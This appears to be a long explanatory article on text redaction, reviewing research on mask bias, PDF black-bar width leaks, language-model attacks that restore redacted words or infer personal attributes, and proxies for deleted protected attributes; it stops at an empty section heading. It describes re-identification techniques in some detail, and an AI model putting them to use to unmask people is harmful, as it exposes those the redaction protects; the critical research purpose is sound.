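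Jain and colleagues avoided filler by using a vision transformer. This kind of network handles a picture as a set of patches, each labelled with its position, so they left out the patches they wanted to delete. Without retraining, the network kept most of its original answers even when large parts of the picture were missing. But leaving patches out works only for models that accept incomplete input, and it doesn't hide the mask. The remaining patches still carry their positions, so in the left-or-right example a retrained transformer could predict the answer from the missing positions.

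Missingness bias can be dangerous in medicine. In Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a vision transformer correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers black out irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour in view, its answer changes to "healthy". They measure the bias by comparing how often a model gives each answer on clean and on masked inputs. If $p_c$ is the share of clean inputs that it puts in class $c$, and $p'_c$ the share of masked ones, then

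$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p'_c \ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

A model that calls half of the clean scans healthy, and four fifths of the masked ones, has a bias of 0.19.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and correct its output. They multiply its raw scores by a matrix and add a constant to each, choosing these numbers so that the corrected answer on a masked input matches the model's answer on the clean one. A model with two possible answers needs only six numbers. On one set of medical images, the correction reduced the bias from 0.17 to 0.009, while changing the model's architecture reduced it only to 0.15. Using a model that accepts incomplete input doesn't always help. On one set of tabular records, a model with built-in support for missing values had twice the bias of the same model with average values filled in.

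The correction takes little compute, but it requires the model's raw scores, which some commercial models don't provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes. The measure also uses only totals, so a model would score zero if it mistook tumours for healthy tissue as often as it mistook healthy tissue for tumours. And if the mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a sensible label for what is left, but the correction still pushes the model towards "tumour".

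### The width of a black bar

In most fonts an m is wider than an i, so the width of a black bar narrows down the word that was there. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko found in *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022) that PDF files can give away more than the width. Microsoft Word's internal figure for the width of a letter differs slightly from the font's. When Word saves a PDF, it adds up these differences along the line, and once the total is large enough it shifts a letter to compensate. The shifts after a name therefore depend on the letters in the name. They are too small to see, but they stay in the file because many redaction tools delete the name without moving the other letters.

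Bland and colleagues simulated redacting a surname set in 10-point type. The surname was drawn from a list of 151,671, so there were 17.2 bits of uncertainty about it. The third column converts the bits into roughly how many names remain possible.

| What the file gives away | Information | Names left, roughly | Chance of guessing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of letters (Courier, where all letters are equally wide) | 2.9 bits | 20,000 | under 1% |
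| Exact width (Times New Roman) | 8.2 bits | 500 | under 1% |
| Width and Word's shifts (Times New Roman) | 12.4 bits | 28 | 11% |

The last column is calculated as if all surnames were equally common. An attacker who knows how common each one is would guess correctly 28% of the time from the width alone and 59% of the time from the width and the shifts together. In Calibri, Word's default font for many years, the second figure is 81%.

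Real documents were much harder. Bland and colleagues checked 769 redacted names in US government reports and freedom-of-information releases against a list of about seven million entries, and only three had a single match. More than half had no match, often because the document gave the name in a form the list didn't include. They conclude that the method is better at ruling names out than at finding the right one. But ruling candidates out can be enough when the list is short. When the hidden word was one of 566 country names, the simulated attacker guessed correctly 77% of the time using the width alone and 94% using the shifts as well.

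The PDF Association, an industry body, examined the US government's release of files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein and called black boxes, "when done correctly", the appropriate way to redact. A correctly drawn box removes the letters, but its width still gives away information about them. Turning the page into an image makes the width harder to measure precisely. In one of Bland and colleagues' tests, this cut the leak from about 11 bits to 8, but it also makes the text unsearchable. The safest option is to replace the name with a meaningless word such as "REDACTED" in the original Word file before making the PDF. That changes the document's layout, which courts and archives sometimes can't accept.

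### Guessing what kind of thing is missing

Leaving labels such as [PERSON] off masks, as some clerks do to reveal less, achieves little if the sentence already makes the type obvious, as in "It happened on ██████". In *RedactBuster*, Beltrame, Conti and colleagues (2024) tested how often it does. In 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, they replaced one sensitive item at a time with asterisks and trained models to sort the hidden items into eight types, including person, place, date and quantity. The best model was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

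Accuracy would probably be lower on real redacted documents. Each hidden character was replaced with one asterisk, which revealed the item's length, and the other sensitive items in the sentence stayed visible. Beltrame and colleagues also added artificial examples, made by blending real ones, before splitting the dataset into training and test sets. These made up more than a quarter of the dataset, and some test examples were therefore partly made from training examples. Even so, the type of a hidden item is usually easy to guess, so leaving off its label protects little.

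As a defence, Beltrame and colleagues also propose replacing five common letters throughout the document with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic а. The two neural networks they tested were then right less than 20% of the time, and their simpler models about 24% of the time on average. But searches for ordinary words would fail, and an attacker could probably undo the swap by running text recognition on an image of the page.

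### Deleting without leaving a mark

A clerk might instead cut the words and close up the gap, since masks give so much away. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models notice such cuts. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and code changes, gave 14 models both the full and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. Models were much better at spotting additions, and three of them scored about 99.5 at finding lines inserted into a poem.

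Fu and colleagues then put the words "missing line" in angle brackets wherever they had made a cut. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The researchers' explanation is that a transformer gives more or less weight to each token in its input, and a clean cut leaves no token to weight. These models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The task is also trivial for a model that can run code, because a short program can compare the two versions.

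An unmarked cut may therefore attract less attention than a black bar. But a model can infer the deleted information without detecting the cut. If someone cuts the whole diagnosis line from the insulin note and asks what condition the man has, the answer is still "diabetes". A clean cut also misleads honest readers, who can't tell that the record is incomplete.

### Realistic substitutes

Another way to hide the mask is to replace it with something plausible, such as a different name or date. *Multi-Token Completion for Text Anonymization* (Madaan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and is small enough for a hospital or court to run on its own computers. One model finds the sensitive passages, and another replaces each with a phrase from a list of about 135,000 taken from Wikipedia. In one court judgment, the system replaced "23 October 1996" with "30 June".

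Substitutes also help to hide the detection model's mistakes. The model caught 93% of the sensitive tokens in the test documents. A name it missed is obviously real on a page of black bars, but doesn't stand out among convincing invented names. The substitutes weren't always convincing, though. An automatic check found that the substitute was the same type of thing as the original in only 66% of cases.

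Text with substitutes can be more useful than text with masks. Madaan and colleagues trained models on clinical notes to work out which phrases refer to the same person or thing, and tested them on unaltered notes. The models scored 0.71 after training on the original notes, 0.51 with masks and 0.62 with substitutes, although the score with masks varied a lot between runs. In a test on summarising court judgments, the choice between masks and substitutes made almost no difference.

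The evidence on privacy is thinner. Four of the researchers read 40 sentences and found no substitute that revealed the original, but they warn that their system can't guarantee anonymity. Unlike black bars, substitutes also put false statements into the record, and a historian or judge who reads "30 June" can't tell that the date is invented.

In the identity, a good substitute removes the mask information but not the feature information. If the clerk replaces "diabetes" with "asthma", a doctor who reads that a man with asthma should continue his insulin would see at once that something is wrong. Hiding the diagnosis requires changing the rest of the note as well. *RedacBench* (2026), which tested eleven language models as redactors, suggests that masking may have reached its limit with current models, and that methods that hide more also make the text less useful.

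## Recovering redacted words, and how far the attacks have been overrated

Charpentier and Lison built a system that tries to restore every masked passage in a redacted document, using a database of other documents. Their reported recovery rate of up to 80% comes from a test in which the database included the original, unredacted document. Without the original, the system recovered about 10% of the passages.

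The system works in stages. Suppose a court has published this sentence after deleting the word "Aachen":

> The applicant lives in the German city of ██████.

A search program first compares the whole redacted ruling with the database and picks the 100 documents that resemble it most in wording and meaning. The system then cuts these into overlapping passages of about 600 characters, and a neural network ranks the passages by how useful they look for this particular gap. Charpentier and Lison trained the network on pairs of gaps and passages, and counted a passage as useful if it contained the deleted words. By that standard, "Aachen is the westernmost city in Germany" suits the gap well, even though it has nothing to do with the applicant. It only suggests Aachen as a candidate. (The standard can also misfire. As they point out, a passage about four objects would count as useful for a sentence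 about somebody's four gold medals.)

Finally, a language model reads the best passages along with the text around the gap and writes its guess into the document. The system repeats this for the remaining masks in random order. Each guess becomes part of the text for the next one, so a mistake can spread. This may have happened in one Polish case, where the system, working without a database, gave the same wrong name to the man who brought the complaint and the official who represented the government.

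Charpentier and Lison tried two language models in this last role. They trained GLM, which has 335 million parameters, for the task, and used Mistral NeMo, which has 12 billion, without further training.

### Where the 80% comes from

They tested the system on 298 Wikipedia biographies, 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and 298 clinical notes about 85 invented patients. Human annotators had chosen what to mask in the rulings. In the biographies and notes, a program had masked every name, place, date and number it detected.

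The table gives the share of masked passages that GLM restored word for word. Each row adds something to the database.

| Contents of the database | Biographies | Court rulings | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.3% | 0.8% | 18.3% |
| Related documents | 7.6% | 11.3% | 18.9% |
| Also the originals of other redacted documents | 9.6% | 14.3% | 42.3% |
| Also the original of the document under attack | 80.1% | 66.0% | 90.9% |

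In the biographies, 88% of the headline figure depends on having the original in the database. But anyone who has the original can compare the two texts and read off every deleted word. The bottom row therefore measures how well the system finds and copies an answer it already has, and the system doesn't do even that reliably. With the original rulings in the database, GLM restored only 29% of the details that identify a person directly, such as names and case numbers. Mistral NeMo, the larger model, restored 15%.

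The other rows are closer to a real attack. For the biographies, the related documents were all the other articles in the English Wikipedia, about 4.7 million, and they improved the result by little more than one percentage point. For the rulings, the gain was about ten points, but the related documents included the court's summaries and reports, plus three articles that a language model had written from each ruling in the test. An attacker would probably find much less about an ordinary case.

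For the clinical notes, the related documents were structured records on the same patients. These hardly helped, although they held many of the answers, and Charpentier and Lison suspect that the system had trouble with the file format. When the system could read the other notes, many of them about the same patients, the share of place names it restored rose from under 1% to 63%, since deleting a patient's home town from one note achieves little if another note still mentions it.

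Much of what the system restores is easy to guess. With no database, GLM restored 51% of words like "first" and "second" in the biographies, but only 0.8% of people's names. When the database contained everything except the original, it restored 2.5% of the names.

Charpentier and Lison's results don't support their conclusion that even modest background knowledge is enough to restore most quasi-identifiers, the details such as a nationality or a date that identify somebody only in combination. On the court rulings, GLM restored 12% of the quasi-identifiers exactly when given related documents, and 15% when it also had the other rulings. Even on a looser measure, which gives partial credit for, say, the right year in an otherwise wrong date, the better of the two models reached just under 50%.

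Filling the gaps also did little to show whom a ruling was about. Charpentier and Lison trained another model to pick the right person from a list of 127 names. Its first choice was right 5.5% of the time with the masks in place, and at most 9% of the time after the system had filled them in, unless the database contained the original.

Even these results may be slightly too high, because Wikipedia and the court's rulings are online, and Charpentier and Lison warn that their language models may have seen them in training. This can't have helped much with the biographies, at least, because a model that had memorised them would have restored far more than 6.3% without a database.

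### When the attacker already has the answer

In *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, Ochs and Habernal (2026) argue that the same problem affects the whole field, and that attacks on redacted text look successful mainly because the secret was already available elsewhere. It may have been in the newspapers or common knowledge about a famous person, or the model may have been trained on the original text (contamination).

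*Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) had several models guess the masked names in 7,673 published rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The court checked the plausible guesses and found that the models had named one person correctly. The researchers then took seven rulings in which they had identified the person themselves, starting from clues such as a case number printed in a newspaper. They collected roughly 100 news articles about each case, mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones, and had a search program pass the most relevant extracts to GPT-4. It named five of the seven people, although it gave the full name only once. Without the articles, no model named any of them.

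Ochs and Habernal object that the articles already contained the names, so the experiment can't show that the redaction was weak. That is fair, but Nyffenegger and colleagues hadn't claimed that it was. They concluded that the risk was minimal for now in the vast majority of cases. Their failed attempts to identify people are also hard to interpret. When they gave GPT-4 fifty of the more promising rulings without the articles, it kept answering that the person was not in the text. It may have been refusing to name people, so these answers don't show that it couldn't.

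*Textwash* (2022) tested a redaction program on short descriptions of 20 celebrities, such as Adele and David Beckham, written by 200 paid participants. After the program masked the identifying details, human readers named the right celebrity 26% of the time. In *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation*, Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) gave the same 1,080 redacted texts to GPT-3.5, which identified the celebrity in 73% of them. When invented details replaced the masks, GPT-3.5 identified nobody until the researchers told it that some of the details were false, and then it identified 50%.

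The 59% that Ochs and Habernal give as the success rate of this attack actually comes from a later step. Patsakis and Lykousas took the original versions of the 784 texts in which GPT-3.5 had identified the celebrity and redacted them again, this time deleting whatever the model picked out as revealing. GPT-3.5 still named the celebrity in 59% of them.

The correction makes the attack look stronger, but it doesn't answer the objection that GPT-3.5 had been trained on a great deal of text about these people. Ochs and Habernal show that ChatGPT can name Emma Watson and fill in the masked details from a few keywords, without the redacted text. They add that one redacted description of Watson, as a feminist actress known for a film franchise, fits Angelina Jolie equally well. A model would give the same answer for both women, as with the letters about Glasgow and Greenock, so it can score well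 on a test that uses celebrities by guessing whoever appears most often in its training data.

An earlier experiment with *Textwash* supports this explanation. Human readers named 18% of very famous people, 2% of people who have a Wikipedia page but aren't widely known, and 1% of people who don't exist. The program was the same for all three groups, so the difference probably comes from what the readers knew. But a language model has information about many more people than those readers do. Nyffenegger and colleagues masked the names in Wikipedia biographies, reworded the text, and gave models the first 1,000 characters. With up to five guesses per biography, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right in 71% of cases. The scoring was lenient, since "Max Orwell" would have counted as correct for George Orwell. A model can therefore use public information to identify people whom most human readers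 wouldn't recognise.

Contamination is clearest in a study of models deliberately trained on the original texts. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on emails, reviews of healthcare providers and court rulings. An attacker then asked the model to complete redacted sentences such as "John Doe lives in ██████, England". According to Ochs and Habernal, these models restored up to 18% of the masked names. Models fine-tuned on the redacted texts restored 0%.

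This suggests that the names came from the models' memory and that the redacted sentences only prompted the recall. The 18% is therefore not evidence that redacted documents themselves reveal names. But Lukas and colleagues were concerned with a different risk, that of a company training a model on private text and then letting outsiders use it. In that case the leak is real, and the 0% is a good argument for redacting the text before training.

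Ochs and Habernal suspect memory in two other cases. A system that Morris and colleagues published in 2022 could sometimes name the subject of a Wikipedia biography after 95% of the words had been removed. Its developers had built it on a network trained on Wikipedia and then trained it further on the same biographies, though they thought memorisation unlikely. The other case is the Polish ruling in Charpentier and Lison's test. Once their system had access to other rulings, it restored the name of the government's representative, because the same official appeared in several of them. Ochs and Habernal argue that the official was a public figure whose name shouldn't have counted as private. The system never found the name of the man who had brought the complaint, even with the original ruling in its database.

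### Two tests on documents the model had probably not seen

Ochs and Habernal then ran two small attacks of their own, choosing documents that were unlikely to be in any training data. The first set was 28 notices that Czech courts had posted online in October 2018. The courts delete the links after at most 30 days, but they had left these files on their servers, and the researchers found the URLs by luck. The notices often give a person's name, date of birth and home address. Ochs and Habernal machine-translated them into English.

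The second set consisted of transcripts of 41 personal travel videos from YouTube. All the videos appeared after 5 August 2025, when OpenAI published the weights of the attacking model, gpt-oss-120b. Each had fewer than 100 views, which made it less likely that the model had been trained on earlier videos from the same channel.

Microsoft's Presidio, a standard redaction tool, masked names, places, organisations and other details. The model then had to list any clues it could find in a document and make three guesses for each mask. A guess counted only if it matched the original exactly.

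| | Czech court notices | Travel videos |
|---|---|---|
| Masked passages | 805 | 1,120 |
| Restored within three guesses | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| Places restored | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| People's names restored | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| Highest share restored in one document | 36% | 52% |
| Documents with nothing restored | 11 of 28 | 10 of 41 |

The 0.8% of Czech names recovered is two masks out of 243. Ochs and Habernal trace the restored names to repeated mentions within a document. One notice contained the same sentence three times, in which a named official certified a true copy, and Presidio had missed the name once, so the model could copy it into the other gaps. The model apparently recovered no name that Presidio had deleted throughout a document.

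In the videos, the model restored about 17 names, but most belonged to public or religious figures, such as Monty Python and Buddha. It did not recover the names of the people who had made the videos, even where they introduced themselves. Places made up about two thirds of what it restored. One family's video still mentioned an "I Love NY gift shop" and a place full of giant billboards, from which the model worked out New York and Times Square. It restored 5 of that video's 17 masks, and would have restored another if "New York City" had counted as a match for "New York".

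These missed mentions are common. *LeakageBench* (2026) tested redaction systems on images of 500 business document pages, which averaged 24 personal details each. The best system left critical details readable on 96.8% of the pages that had any. Nobody has to infer a detail that is still on the page, so this is the same sort of failure as drawing a black rectangle over text that remains in the file.

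Ochs and Habernal call their own success rate alarming, but their criticisms of other attacks apply to it too. As they acknowledge, the internet is full of descriptions of popular tourist sights, so the model could recognise Times Square without having seen the video. They also didn't measure how many masks the model could fill without reading the document. When a Czech notice gave no clue to a name, the model guessed common ones such as "Jan Novák". None of the names they checked belonged to anyone in the notices, but if one had, the test would have counted the guess as a privacy breach even though the model hadn't got the name from the notice.

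However, a determined attacker could do better. Ochs and Habernal used a single prompt and a model from 2025 with no access to a search engine. The machine translation may also have removed some clues from the Czech notices, though it may have made Presidio miss more names.

### What real attackers know

Real attackers read newspapers and use search engines, so a test that rules out both will understate the danger. Ochs and Habernal reply that redaction can't protect a name that has already appeared in the press. This is true of the name, but a court usually wants to hide the connection between the name and the rest of the ruling. If a newspaper names a man convicted of fraud, and the ruling also describes his depression and debts, a reader who matches the two learns about the depression and debts from the ruling. With the article as K and his medical history as S, $I(S;R\mid K)$ can be large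 even though K contains his name.

Such matches do harm people. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that over about a decade, at least 18 convicts in Switzerland asked to change their names after somebody identified them.

But there has to be some limit to what a test assumes the attacker knows. European data protection law refers to the means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use, without saying how much the attacker knows. On the strictest reading, nobody should be able to link a redacted document to any other document about the person, including the original. Ochs and Habernal cite legal scholars who redacted court rulings to that standard and found the result useless. Courts have to keep the originals, and an attacker who has them can always match them to the redacted versions. Charpentier and Lison's 80% also assumes that the attacker has the originals.

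Some realistic attackers fall between these extremes. Patsakis and Lykousas describe two organisations that share some clients and exchange redacted files about them. One could train a model on its own unredacted files and use it to fill in the other's redactions. This is plausible for two hospitals or two banks, but their celebrity experiment doesn't measure the risk because it relied on public knowledge. *R.R* (2025) studies an attacker who has the redacted version of a model's training data and can query the model, and argues that such data are practical to obtain.

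An attack on redacted text can therefore answer three different questions, and each calls for its own remedy.

| Question | Closest evidence | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does the redacted document reveal the secret by itself? | Czech notices: 5.5% of masked passages, almost no names | Catch missed mentions and delete more of the context |
| Does it reveal the secret together with public sources? | Swiss rulings: 5 of 7 people, with articles collected by hand | Delete details that the press also reports, such as case numbers |
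| Does the model remember the original? | GPT-2: up to 18% of names, against 0% after training on redacted text | Redact the text before training on it |

We can't distinguish between these from a single success rate. If a model names the person in a ruling, the court needs to know whether it used the ruling, a newspaper or its memory. The evidence for the middle row is especially thin. It consists of seven rulings chosen because people had already solved them, so it shows that such matching is possible but not how often it would work.

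### What a fair test would need

A fair test requires defining in advance what the attacker knows and can do. Ochs and Habernal call for formal models of this, like those cryptographers use. The test also needs comparisons that separate the possible sources of success. Having the model guess without the document shows how often it would succeed by guessing common names alone. Giving it the document, and then also a search engine that excludes the original, shows how much each adds.

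Researchers can test for memorization by comparing a model before and after it is trained on the unredacted text. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) does this for models fine-tuned on private records. Counting the model's top 50 guesses, fine-tuning raised the recovery of people's cities by 15.6% when the attacker had the redacted record and by 4.7% when the attacker knew only the person's name. So a redacted record can help an attacker extract information the model memorized during training.

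Suitable test documents are hard to find. Researchers need to know the deleted words to mark the guesses, but the model must never have seen them. Public collections of medical notes don't let researchers mark the guesses, because the hospitals removed the real names before releasing them. Court rulings that give names are online, so they may be in the training data. A few models have fully public training data, which lets researchers check for overlap, but Ochs and Habernal consider these models much weaker than the leading commercial ones.

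Artificial documents avoid some of these problems but can distort the result in either direction. A model asked to invent an American patient may well choose a common name like "James Smith", and an attacking model may guess the same name for the same reason, which would make redaction look less effective than it is. Artificial text may also lack the small connections found in real documents between a person's job, town and habits. This would make redaction look more effective than it is.

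The remaining option is real private documents, which hospitals and companies have good reasons not to hand over. Those that cooperate may insist that the data stay on their premises. Ochs and Habernal asked their university's ethics board for permission to use leaked documents instead, and promised to publish only the method and aggregate statistics. The board refused, saying that a public institution can't legally use leaked personal data without the consent of the people concerned, and that a working attack could expose people in documents already in circulation. It suggested using artificial data instead.

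Ochs and Habernal accept the legal obstacle but dispute the board's other points. Security researchers routinely publish attacks on encryption so that others can fix the weaknesses. Ochs and Habernal think attacks on redacted text should be published too, because keeping them secret lets institutions go on releasing badly protected text. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can update its encryption software but nobody can recall a court ruling that thousands of people have downloaded.

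They conclude that public researchers currently can't test redaction in a way that is both trustworthy and reproducible. This seems right for leaked or confidential files, but there are partial workarounds. Volunteers could write about their own lives and consent to the attack, although they might leave out whatever they most wanted to hide. In the Swiss study, the court kept the names and checked the researchers' guesses, so the researchers could test real rulings without receiving the answers. But the court agreed to only a limited number of checks, and nobody else can repeat them without its help.

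## Inferring a deleted attribute from proxies

Banks and employers often leave protected attributes, such as sex and ethnicity, out of the data they give a model, so that it can't discriminate on those grounds. Researchers call this practice fairness through unawareness. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) formally defines a model as fair in this sense if it doesn't explicitly use protected attributes in its predictions. That is easy to check, but information about a deleted attribute usually remains in proxies, which are permitted features that correlate with it, as a postcode does with ethnicity.

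Orchestras ran into this problem when they began holding auditions behind a curtain. The judges couldn't see the players but could still hear their shoes, which can reveal a player's gender. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019) reports that orchestras now commonly also put down a carpet or ask players to take their shoes off.

### How weak proxies add up

Suppose an employer deletes sex from job applications, and half of the applicants are women. One applicant, a woman, mentions four ordinary details about herself. The table uses invented percentages and gives, after each detail, the probability that the applicant is a woman.

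| Detail | Women who mention it | Men who mention it | Probability that the applicant is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 50% |
| Volunteers at a school | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Took a year or more off work | 30% | 12% | 83% |
| Has a degree in languages | 12% | 6% | 91% |
| Has worked part-time | 36% | 12% | 97% |

As with the clues to Anna's city, each detail multiplies the odds, here by the ratio between its two percentages. None of them would raise the probability above 75% on its own, but together they make the odds 30 to 1. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum. Here $p_i$ is the share of women who mention detail $i$, and $q_i$ the share of men:

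$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})}=\sum_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}=1+1.3+1+1.6=4.9$$

Many scoring models are weighted sums of features, so suitable weights on four features are enough to replace the deleted column. Training will produce such weights if they improve the predictions. If past recruiters marked women down, a model trained to predict their decisions will be more accurate if it lowers scores for career breaks and part-time work.

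The example overstates how well these four details reveal an applicant's sex. It treats the details as independent among women and among men, but people who take a career break are also more likely to work part-time, so the 97% in the last row is too high. Only about one woman in 390 would mention all four details, and across all applicants, the best possible guess from these details is right only 67% of the time. But real applications contain many more than four details. If 25 independent details each pointed to the right sex 60% of the time, guessing the sex that most of them pointed to would be right 85% of the time. With 101 such details, it would be right 98% of the time.

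When the remaining features carry the attribute this well, researchers call it a redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes discrimination that replaces an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. It gives the example of Facebook, where deleting the fields for a man's sex and for whom he is interested in almost certainly wouldn't hide his sexual orientation, because an earlier study had found that the orientation of his male friends helps to predict it. The best-known case is redlining, in which lenders refuse or limit services to whole neighbourhoods, usually because the residents are poor or people of colour. A redlining lender knows what the postcode stands for, but Dwork and colleagues point out that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has noticed it. *Equality of Opportunity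 in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls fairness through unawareness ineffective because of redundant encodings.

### Predictable, represented or used

Arguments about proxies often run three claims together, although each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Somebody could predict the attribute from the input | A classifier recovers it for new people more often than guessing from the base rate would |
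| The model represents the attribute | Researchers can read it off the internal activity of the model that makes the decision, and more easily than off the raw input |
| The decision depends on the attribute | The decision changes when researchers change only the signals of the attribute |

By the data-processing inequality, if a model's decisions depend on a deleted attribute, that attribute must be at least partly predictable from the remaining input. But the decisions don't necessarily depend on every attribute that can be predicted from the input. An X-ray may clearly show whether the patient is a man or a woman, even though a model that looks for broken ribs doesn't use that information.

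A model can also disadvantage a group without representing it. If a hiring model marks applicants down for career breaks because past recruiters did, women will do worse on average, even if the model has no representation of sex. A woman rejected for a career break loses the job just as she would if the model had inferred her sex, but erasing any representation of sex from the model would not help her.

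### Guessing where Reddit users live

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested how much a language model can infer about people from what they write online. They took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled eight attributes by hand, including location, income and sex. GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from each person's comments. It didn't need a stated address to guess a location. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used particularly in Melbourne.

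GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers felt quite certain about. Its accuracy was 97.8% on sex and 86.2% on location, but only 62.5% on income, which had just 40 labels. Labelling the profiles took about 112 hours, and the researchers estimate that GPT-4 did the work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost.

They then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft, which replaced the places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers it detected with asterisks. Accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool doesn't look for signs of a person's sex, so this part of the test left sex out and covered location, age, occupation, place of birth and income. The researchers had also rated how hard each attribute was to infer:

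| Difficulty for a human reader | Accuracy on the original | Accuracy after the anonymiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The anonymiser worked best on the easiest cases, where people had mostly stated the attribute outright. Deleting such a statement helps because it is often the only clue. At levels 2 and 3, the evidence tends to be spread over slang, habits and passing remarks, which the tool doesn't recognise as personal. Level 4 cases often depended on something a reader could look up, like a local event, and the tool does delete event names. The last row is too small to mean much, since its percentages correspond to 9 and then 8 correct guesses out of 13.

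The 85.5% figure measures agreement with a careful human reader, because the labels are the researchers' own inferences from the profiles, not facts the users confirmed. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to discuss themselves, and scored only attributes that a human had managed to infer, so the study doesn't measure what share of Reddit users a model could locate. It does show that an ordinary anonymiser leaves in much of what a human could work out, and that a model from 2023 could already find it cheaply.

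### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues used three large collections of chest X-rays to train neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient from a given racial group than to a random patient from outside it. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

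For Black patients, the networks reached 0.94 to 0.99. They reached 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from a collection they hadn't trained on, so they weren't relying only on patterns specific to one hospital. On mammograms, the best result was 0.81.

The researchers then tried to destroy the signal. Shrinking the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases, a network given only one ninth of the picture did almost as well as one given all of it. The networks also predicted race well from pictures filtered to keep only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays.

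Nobody knows what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a patient's diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, diagnoses and body-mass index raised the AUC to 0.65. However, a network trained on images with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, so disease may matter more than the result for diagnoses alone suggests. A hospital can't selectively delete the signal without knowing where it is.

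The finding doesn't extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tried the same with ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but they were much worse at predicting race and seemed to do so indirectly, through other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. However, *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from data as simple as vital signs alone.

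All these networks were trained to predict race, so they are evidence only that race can be predicted. They aren't evidence that a network trained to find pneumonia represents race, let alone that its diagnoses depend on it. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they established no new disparities between groups, but they also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. Their experiments don't support that claim. Earlier studies had found that diagnostic models make more mistakes on some groups, which would be worrying whatever the cause, but a model can do worse on a group without recognising it.

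### Deleting "she" from a biography

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies and removed the first sentence of each, which named the person's occupation. They trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had, once using the remaining text and once with the person's first name and eleven words, such as "she", "his" and "Mr", also deleted.

The deletion left some information about gender. A separate network, trained on equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, predicted gender correctly 68.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. The words it relied on most were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". This was partly because the list of deleted words omitted explicit terms such as "woman" and "female". But so many ordinary words correlate with gender that the researchers thought deleting them all was infeasible.

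For each occupation, they measured how much more often the classifier recognised one gender than the other. With $Y$ as the true occupation, $\hat{Y}$ as the predicted one and $G$ as gender:

$$\text{gap}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y\mid G=\text{female},\,Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y\mid G=\text{male},\,Y=y)$$

Before the gender words were removed, the simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it identified. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would therefore get a list with a smaller share of women than the profession has.

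Deleting the gender words shrank the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same. But the gaps stayed large for some occupations, and they still tended to disadvantage whichever gender was in the minority. For the simplest classifier, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

There is some evidence that the classifiers were inferring gender and using it. After the deletion, the neural network gave more weight to the word "women" when it predicted occupations. It also gave a lot of weight to "she" when the researchers put that word back, although the word had not appeared in any training biography. The network had started from word vectors trained on other web text, which already contained information about what "she" means, so here too background knowledge undid part of the deletion.

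But De-Arteaga and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the remaining gaps. Men and women in the same occupation may have different specialities, and a classifier that recognises some specialities better than others would produce a gap without inferring gender. The cleanest test of whether a classifier depends on gender is to swap only the gender words. When the researchers did this with classifiers trained on the full text, between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed. Deletion leaves no gender words to swap, which makes this dependence harder to test.

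### Résumés without names

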